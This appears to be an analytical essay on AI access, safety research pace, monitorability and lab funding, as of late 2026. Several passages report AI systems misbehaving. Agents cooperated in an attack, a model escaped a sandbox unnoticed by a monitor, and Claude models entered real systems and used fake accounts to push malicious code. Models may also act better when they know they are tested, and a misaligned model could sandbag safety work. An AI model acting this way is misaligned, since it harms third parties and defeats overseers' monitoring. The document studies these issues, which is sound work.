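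Altman defends public access more strongly than most, but he does not think it is enough. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input, would go well for people. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he wants limits on how fast and how far it can go, and that he called these more important than letting everyone use the models before labs use them for automated research.

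### One superintelligence or many

Altman supports wide access partly because he fears concentrated power. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that he describes two ways AI could go badly wrong. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful. He thinks fear of the first could bring about the second, because people who feel a need to protect the world may be willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

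In October 2026 Altman set out an alternative in an interview published by Cheeky Pint (2026) as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. He would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an enormous IQ. Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future, as Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that Altman thinks society is robust because many people cooperate and keep each other in check, and hopes that many AIs would do the same. Altman adds that the models must still want people to stay in control.

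The same month, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three possible paths for AI, as The Information first reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) lists them as an international regulator like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the main labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop the others. Altman preferred the regulator and opposed the single company, but said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. Each lab can reason this way, which results in a race that one of them might win.

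Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on whether the sound ones can stop the misaligned ones and how independent their faults are. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If they are built independently, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten are then much worse than one if a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe alone. If the sound AIs can stop up to five misaligned ones, the risk falls to about three in a million. But if all ten share the same fault, because they come from the same lab or learned from the same data, the risk is back to 5%.

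The Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that separate AI agents will act independently. The agents worked in separate environments, but most were copies of the same model, and hundreds of them cooperated in an attack when they might have stopped one another. A trillion AIs from two or three companies could have the same weakness.

Wide access to AI can protect people from a would-be dictator and also expose them to terrorists. A would-be dictator needs many people to go along, and they can resist better if they also have good AI. But a terrorist may need little help to release a virus, and the good intentions of everyone else will not prevent it. If one person in ten million would use AI this way, 500 million users would include 50 of them. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a personal view from someone who works on strategy at OpenAI, predicts that the problem will recur as AI gains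 further abilities after hacking. Ball expects an urgent effort each time to use the new ability for good before malicious people use it for harm.

Public release also spreads power less than Altman suggests. The developer still decides who may use the model and on what terms, and it can run far more copies than a customer can afford. Open weights would spread power further, but users could then remove the safeguards.

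Altman's alternative also needs a limit on how capable any one AI becomes, since a trillion slightly superhuman AIs could not easily restrain one that was vastly more intelligent. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accept this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). They say competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they want labs to agree on limits relative to human ability and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

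## What it means for safety research to keep pace

Whether developers can go on releasing stronger models depends on premise 4, that safety research keeps pace. People judge this by three different standards. The first is whether safety research gets a fixed share of a lab's money, staff and computing power. The second is whether the lab shows, before each release, that the model's risk is below a stated level. The third, which the premise itself uses, is whether the gap between what models can do and what their developers can vouch for is kept from widening.

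### How a lab can keep its promise and fall behind

Suppose a lab's total computing power doubles every year, and the lab always gives 20% of it to safety research. Suppose also that the longest task its models can complete on their own, measured in hours of human work, doubles every year. The longest task on which the lab can show that the models behave as intended grows by only 50% a year, because extra computing power helps safety research less.

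| Year | Share for safety | Computing power for safety | Ability | Assurance | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 units | 8 hours | 4 hours | 12 months |
| 1 | 20% | 40 units | 16 hours | 6 hours | 17 months |
| 2 | 20% | 80 units | 32 hours | 9 hours | 22 months |
| 3 | 20% | 160 units | 64 hours | 13.5 hours | 27 months |

The lag is the time since the models' ability was at the level that safety research can assure today. By year 3, the lab uses eight times as much computing power for safety as it did at the start, but it has fallen 15 months further behind.

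Judging by results gives a different answer. If no task shorter than 100 hours could lead to a catastrophe, every model in the table would be safe to release, however little the lab understood it. Ability would pass 100 hours about eight months after the last row, and assurance would take another four years to reach 100 hours.

A developer could accept a widening gap between capabilities and safety research if it really would stop releasing stronger models at that point and wait, but if it expects to keep releasing them, it needs the gap to stay closed, or at least to stop growing.

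### Safety's share of a lab's resources

Inputs ought to be the easiest of the three to check, since computing power is physical and countable, but there is little public information about how much of it labs spend on safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes for illustration that a lab gives 5% to safety research, 50% to research on stronger models and 45% to customers. He also cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, but safety's share cannot be worked out from that total.

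A group of leading AI researchers has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If budgets followed Gan's split, safety would get 5 parts in 55, or about 9%, so labs would have to more than triple that share to reach a third.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety research. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on how to align superintelligence. In May 2024 both of its leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised amount.

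Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company acquired more, because the 20% applied only to what it had secured by 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, that 20% would fall to 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four.

Reserving a share of future computing power for safety research would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to decide what counts. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a lab under pressure to meet a quota could relabel such work without doing anything new. The advantage of a fixed share is that a lab can commit to it before anyone agrees on how dangerous the models are.

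### Thresholds and risk reports

Labs try to judge safety by results through their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework names a kind of catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold by describing an ability that would make it much more likely. The lab tests each new model for that ability. If the lab finds the ability or can't rule it out, it must put specified safeguards in place before going further. These might be filters on dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

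Thresholds describe abilities because nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. A lab therefore also has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this argument claim by claim. On misalignment, it argues that the company's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

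The final risk depends heavily on what probabilities words like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" stand for. If they mean 1% and 70%, the remaining risk is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 60%, it is 5% × 40%, or 2%, which is nearly seven times as high.

The report also judges that misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use of the models than through outside use. A threshold that applies only at release would therefore miss most of this risk.

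METR has reviewed several of these arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions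 and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A model's limited ability is a good reason to release it, but that reason stops applying as models improve. The lab in the table was in the same position, because each model passed while the lab's ability to vouch for the next one fell further behind. If METR is right, Anthropic met the results standard in July without showing that safety research was keeping pace.

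### Faster progress and Anthropic's threshold

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data on tests, staffing and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

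The main public evidence is the capability index AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

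*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore can't check that evidence, although METR was free to publish its overall conclusions.

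A doubling of speed makes premise 4 much harder to satisfy. In the table, ability would double every six months, so assurance would have to quadruple every year to keep the lag constant. METR measured only ability, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for safety research. The finding therefore raises the standard safety research has to meet, but it does not prove that the gap is widening.

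Anthropic's framework has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, whether observed or only expected. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought later evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

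On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The framework worked in one respect, since the company applied its rule before it thought the observed evidence alone required it to. But for about three months, the public had only the more reassuring version of a close judgment. The August report also lists changes to two of the thresholds, those for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders can't treat a limit that the developer can change as a fixed level of risk.

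### Watching what models do

Assurance depends partly on being able to see what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A developer can have another AI system review this text and the model's actions and flag anything that looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what a system is doing from such evidence.

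In an earlier study, OpenAI found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might not last. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than previous ones. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a similar trend across the models the institute tests before release. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. As 凤凰网 reports, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Reading a model's reasoning becomes less informative as the model can do more without writing anything down.

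This happened faster than some specialists expected. Using data up to April 2026, one research team predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, now puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks, although it did too well for the test to measure it precisely.

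AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The researchers had switched off its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test therefore measures what a model can do when told to escape, and provides little evidence of how often it would try on its own.

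Even so, these findings count against premise 4 more directly than METR's estimate of speed does. In the table, assurance always grew, though too slowly, whereas here greater ability is weakening one of the main tools for providing it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already judged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

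### Where safety research has advanced

Monitors are improving too. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that people can direct to look for different problems by changing its instructions. Across 15,971 examples of model reasoning, it beat general-purpose AI models by 1 to 31 percentage points on detailed judgements and by 12 to 28 on broader ones. It also handled reasoning that models had shortened or disguised. But a better monitor can't recover reasoning that a model never writes down, so this progress helps most with models that still need to write out their reasoning. Google DeepMind says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than its predecessors but still writes legible and informative reasoning, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

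Developers can also use AI to search for misbehaviour in far more records than people could read. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real outside systems after being told that it was in a simulation. The scan missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, in which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of 481 million records for Claude to review. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is progress in detection, but one of the incidents had gone unnoticed for seven months, during which the company trained and used much stronger models.

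Evidence that models behave better can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of an AISI test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models did better when researchers examined the same kind of behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Better training would be a credit to safety research, but if the cause is greater awareness, the models may behave no better in real use and the tests have become less informative.

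Interpretability research, which tries to understand models from the inside, might eventually make up for the loss of visible reasoning. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team would shift its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but the team was making better progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

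The change of plan is partly an admission that the more ambitious research was moving too slowly. It is also sensible, because a useful tool in 2027 may be worth more than a full theory that arrives after the models it was meant to explain. Safety research is advancing in several areas, but there is little evidence that it is keeping pace overall. The loss of visible reasoning is the clearest example of it falling behind.

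### Buying time with a ceiling and a deadline

If safety research is falling behind, slower development could help it catch up, and several economists have tried to work out how much. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. The danger at any moment is the monthly hazard, the rate at which people would lose control of AI given that they have not lost it yet:

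hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of current ability in the world for a month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger of the current model and every later one.

Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. A regulator wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed about 5% a month and that no new ability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay would let a rival catch up.

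Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it nearly six times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no policy can keep both promises.

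A lab can come close to this limit by stopping development for a year, putting everything into safety, and then following its original path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to develop its models at the original speed, and can use the rest for more safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the lab can shorten the stop to 7.5 months, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

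Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this. He derived the number from the AI Futures Project, which judged that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same result. Because his figures are based on the forecasters' judgement, they can't confirm it.

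Gan also assumes that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, and that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power. For example, the lab can learn from models already in use. Under these assumptions, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. If this is roughly right, a promise about inputs will do little to close the gap unless developers also slow down.

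The model does not settle whether to release an AI system, because the hazard it describes depends on how capable the system is, not on whether a hundred employees or a hundred million customers use it.

### Who gives up computing power for safety

Wide public access and safety research compete for the same chips. In his paper on the allocation of computing power, Gan uses the same model to compare two ways of freeing up computing power for more safety research. If it comes from serving customers, they get less service now, but stronger models arrive on time. If it comes from research on stronger models, development slows. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models.

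Which choice harms customers less depends on how much computing power they would get once development reaches its end point and frees some up. If they would get more than 63.5% of the total, delaying that point would harm them a great deal, so they should give up some service now. If they would get less, research on stronger models should give up some computing power too. Gan considers two cases. In one, customers end up with 95% of the total. In the other, they stay at 45% because the freed machines are unsuitable for serving them.

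If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, and most of the extra safety work is done early, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Early work is more valuable because it protects against everything that comes later. These results depend on the same productivity assumptions as before, including diminishing returns.

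The answer changes for a lab that spends most of its computing power on research on stronger models. If that share is above 64%, the computing power for safety should come from this research, even if customers could use everything that cutting it would free. The lab whose accounts show at least 73% of computing power going to purposes other than paying customers seems to be in that position, if most of that 73% is research on stronger models. Such a lab would sacrifice least by developing its next model more slowly to make room for safety work, and the public could keep access to the current one.

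### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who knows less than the developer. In their setting, people learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, and nobody can undo an expansion. The developer gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it tends to expand the technology too fast.

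They prove that, in the worst case, the regulator can do no better than to cap how far the technology may expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The cap might apply to the ability of new models or to the number of users. A regulator could, for example, allow one million users in the first quarter and ten million in the second if no serious harm appears. The developer is free to stay below the cap, and the proof relies on this being safe. A developer that is more eager to expand than society is will hold back only if it has bad news or sees a reason to wait for more information, and society benefits from its caution either way.

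Under these assumptions, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would still want to follow later. A regulator that used taxes below the cap to fine-tune the developer's behaviour would later have reason to change them.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model, safety research has no effect, and waiting helps only because people learn whether the technology is dangerous. In an extension, safety research can make a dangerous technology safe over time, and its chance of success stays the same or falls as the technology expands. They do not estimate the rate of success. The best policy has the same form at any rate, but a regulator would need to estimate the rate to decide where to set the cap. Their result therefore supports speed limits in general but does not show that any particular limit would give safety research enough time.

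### Using AI to make AI safe

Developers often argue that pausing model development wouldn't let safety research catch up, because the research needs the newest models. Some faults appear only in capable models, so researchers can't study them before those models exist. The models also help with the research, as Claude did when it reviewed millions of records. Gan notes that Amodei considers safety research far more productive with today's models than it was a few years ago.

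The reply is that the same models also speed up the capability research that safety research is trying to catch up with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Suppose AI capability rises by ten points a year on some scale and safety assurance by five, so the gap grows by five. If AI doubles the speed of both, the gap grows by ten. To stop the gap from growing, AI would have to make safety research four times as fast while making capability research only twice as fast.

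There is some reason to expect the opposite. METR's evidence of acceleration is clearest for tasks with clear answers, which many questions in safety research lack. AI is well suited to searching records for known kinds of misbehaviour, but not to deciding whether a model would behave the same way unobserved. A misaligned model might also do safety work badly on purpose. Anthropic's risk report treats this as a separate danger when a model spreads the poor work thinly over many tasks, making it hard to spot.

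A lab could help safety research keep pace by choosing what its models work on. It could give its safety researchers access to the models first, or reserve most of the models' working time for safety research. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November is a small step of this kind. A quota would be difficult to apply because the lab would have to decide which research counts as safety.

Researchers can already study capable models through internal use and limited release, which weakens the argument that safety research needs public release. Safety research also does not always need a stronger model, since researchers have not yet fixed the faults of existing ones.

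The value of a pause depends on whether lessons from earlier models still apply to their successors. Gan's plan to stop first and develop later assumes that they do. A later pause could achieve more if early lessons lose their value or if stronger models make safety research much more productive, but it would come too late for any danger that arose before it.

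## The case for raising large amounts of capital

A lab that slows down its next model to make room for safety research still has to pay for its computers, and its investors still expect a return. Premise 5 is that wide access and safety research both need large amounts of capital, and that raising it does not undermine premise 4. The argument for the first half is that frontier models need expensive computing power, which donations cannot pay for, so developers turn to investors. Investors want returns, which depend on revenue from many users. If all this is true, public release is both what the capital is for and how investors get their money back.

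### From computing power to paying customers

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that when he and his colleagues first measured how models improve with scale, a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they predicted the trend would continue up to $10 billion. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Spending still rises about tenfold a year because better models are worth more.

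If the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of four each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $63 million in two years. A developer therefore needs enormous sums only if it wants to stay at the frontier. A developer content to stay two years behind could spend far less, but it could not study the faults of the newest models or sell to customers who want the best ones.

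Donations look far too small to fund frontier AI development. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI that year "petty cash" compared with what the lab would need. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, several times what the largest charitable foundations give away.

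Investors have supplied the money so far. In spring 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round that valued it at $965 billion (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). By October it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of that (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its stock market listing in November brought in another $81 billion, although the company planned for existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares in the listing and keep the proceeds.

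Commitments on this scale make sense only if sales keep growing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* put OpenAI's planned spending on computing infrastructure at about $1 trillion in 2025, when its revenue was running at a little over $13 billion a year. At that rate, the plans would have cost about 77 years of revenue.

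The last step in this argument is the weakest, because revenue does not have to come from the general public. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, including more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. Even at those minimum amounts, they paid over $5 billion in total. A developer could check the identity of 12,000 organisations, so it might keep much of this income under a large but limited release. But these customers can switch to a rival with a better model, so the need for revenue pushes a developer to sell its newest model quickly, though not necessarily to everyone.

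### How OpenAI changed its structure to raise money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no legal structure it knew of would let it raise the money while serving its mission. It created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* reports that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

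OpenAI later explained the cap as a way to remove the incentive to take catastrophic risks for unlimited profit. The cap could do this only when profits were close to the limit. An investor who has not yet received anything gains from each extra sale just as an ordinary shareholder does, so the cap did little to reduce the pressure to release an ordinary product early.

In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* (December 2024), OpenAI argued for changing its corporate structure. It noted that major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and wrote that it once again needed "more capital than we'd imagined". Investors were willing to provide it, but at this scale they wanted conventional shares.

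According to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, investors in two funding rounds also reportedly had the right to claw back $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not remove its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. The nonprofit kept control, but OpenAI removed its profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate. But competition between several labs also makes each more eager to release, which is when a limit on the rewards for risk would be most useful.

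In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and its 27% stake was worth $135 billion, so the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

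Critics argued that the nonprofit had given up something worth much more than its 26% stake. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which estimated the loss at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether the nonprofit lost anything depends on how successful the company becomes. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually had $3 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion under the caps, compared with $780 billion from a 26% stake. If the company had $500 billion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $130 billion from the stake. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years, which would make up some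 of the difference in the first case.

For safety, the foundation's incentives matter more than the size of its stake. OpenAI presented the nonprofit's resources growing with the company as an advantage, but this also means that the body with the power to stop a dangerous release would lose money by doing so. Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion in late March 2026. At that price, a 26% stake would be worth over $220 billion, although new share issues may have reduced the foundation's share.

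### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

Anthropic's case for raising capital begins with the claim that safety research needs frontier models. OpenAI also made this claim in 2023, when it wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A lab that doesn't build frontier models depends on others for access to the systems it wants to study.

Anthropic adds that a leading company can change how its rivals behave. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and insists that it doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says that other companies adopt safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. He says competition for staff also influences rivals. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such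 conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

A small change at several large rivals could matter more than anything one lab does. If rivals with combined budgets of $200 billion raised the share they spend on safety research by one percentage point, they would spend another $2 billion on it.

Amodei's best example is the Responsible Scaling Policy. He told CFR that Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that other companies followed within months. Governments were asking for safety policies at about the same time, so Anthropic's example may not have been the only cause. In a more recent case, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. An agreement between the White House and AI companies soon called for similar steps across the industry.

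Examples of rivals following Anthropic are harder to find when restraint is expensive. Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei says the delay had real commercial costs but set the company's culture. That may be true, but the delay did not lead competitors to wait.

Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz reads the company's securities filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, investors are funding the kind of acceleration that makes it hardest for safety research to keep pace. He also thought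 the filing played down the company's willingness to pay for safety and ruled out slowing down alone. A month later, however, Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own.

### Who can say no to a release

Both companies reply that their governance protects their missions from investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance that purpose against the interests of its shareholders and of the people its conduct affects.

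As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal form that lets its directors refuse a profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) illustrates this with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The law professor Stavros Gadinis explains that Twitter's directors could not have turned down such a high price without failing in their duty to shareholders, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors can hold back a profitable model, but the legal form does not oblige them to. Experts told the Associated Press, which wrote the article, that the filing leaves the company wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society.

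It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint four of the seven. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority in April 2026. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Ordinary investors therefore can't vote out the board for delaying a release. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and employees who own shares have their own financial interest.

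*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) looks at who decides on releases in practice. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on low marginal risk. This rule is useful because every lab in a race can argue that its own release adds little risk. To enforce the trust agreement, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. In a company worth over a trillion dollars, that could require a stake on the order of $100 billion.

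OpenAI has a stronger check on releases, at least on paper. Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. But under an agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the other foundation directors also sit on the company's board. The tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

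OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal powers can be weak in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about safety. Even so, directors who want to block a lucrative release now know that they could lose their seats.

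A company also needs enough money to survive a delay. Sharma suggests that boards work out what would happen if a launch slipped by 90 days. Anthropic would pass this test easily. Its revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $2 billion were non-cash. If every customer had stopped paying for 90 days, the company would have used about an eighth of the $131 billion it had on hand. A delayed launch would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for existing models. In this respect, capital makes it easier to be cautious. The danger comes later, if computing bills based on expected rapid growth come due and that growth has not happened.

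### A bigger budget at the same share

Suppose a lab keeps spending 5% of its budget on safety research as that budget grows from $10 billion to $50 billion. Safety spending rises from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion, while all other spending rises from $9.5 billion to $47.5 billion. Defenders of raising capital can point to the extra $2 billion for safety, and critics to the extra $38 billion for everything else, some of which serves customers and much of which makes models stronger.

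Safety spending and other spending have both grown fivefold, so the effect on risk depends on how much each increase changes the danger of the models and the lab's ability to control them. Suppose risk equals danger divided by control, and both grow more slowly than spending. If control grows with the square root of safety spending, it rises by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.24. If danger grows with other spending to the power of 0.3, it rises by a factor of 5^0.3, or 1.62. Risk then falls by about 28%. If the exponents are swapped, risk rises by about 38%.

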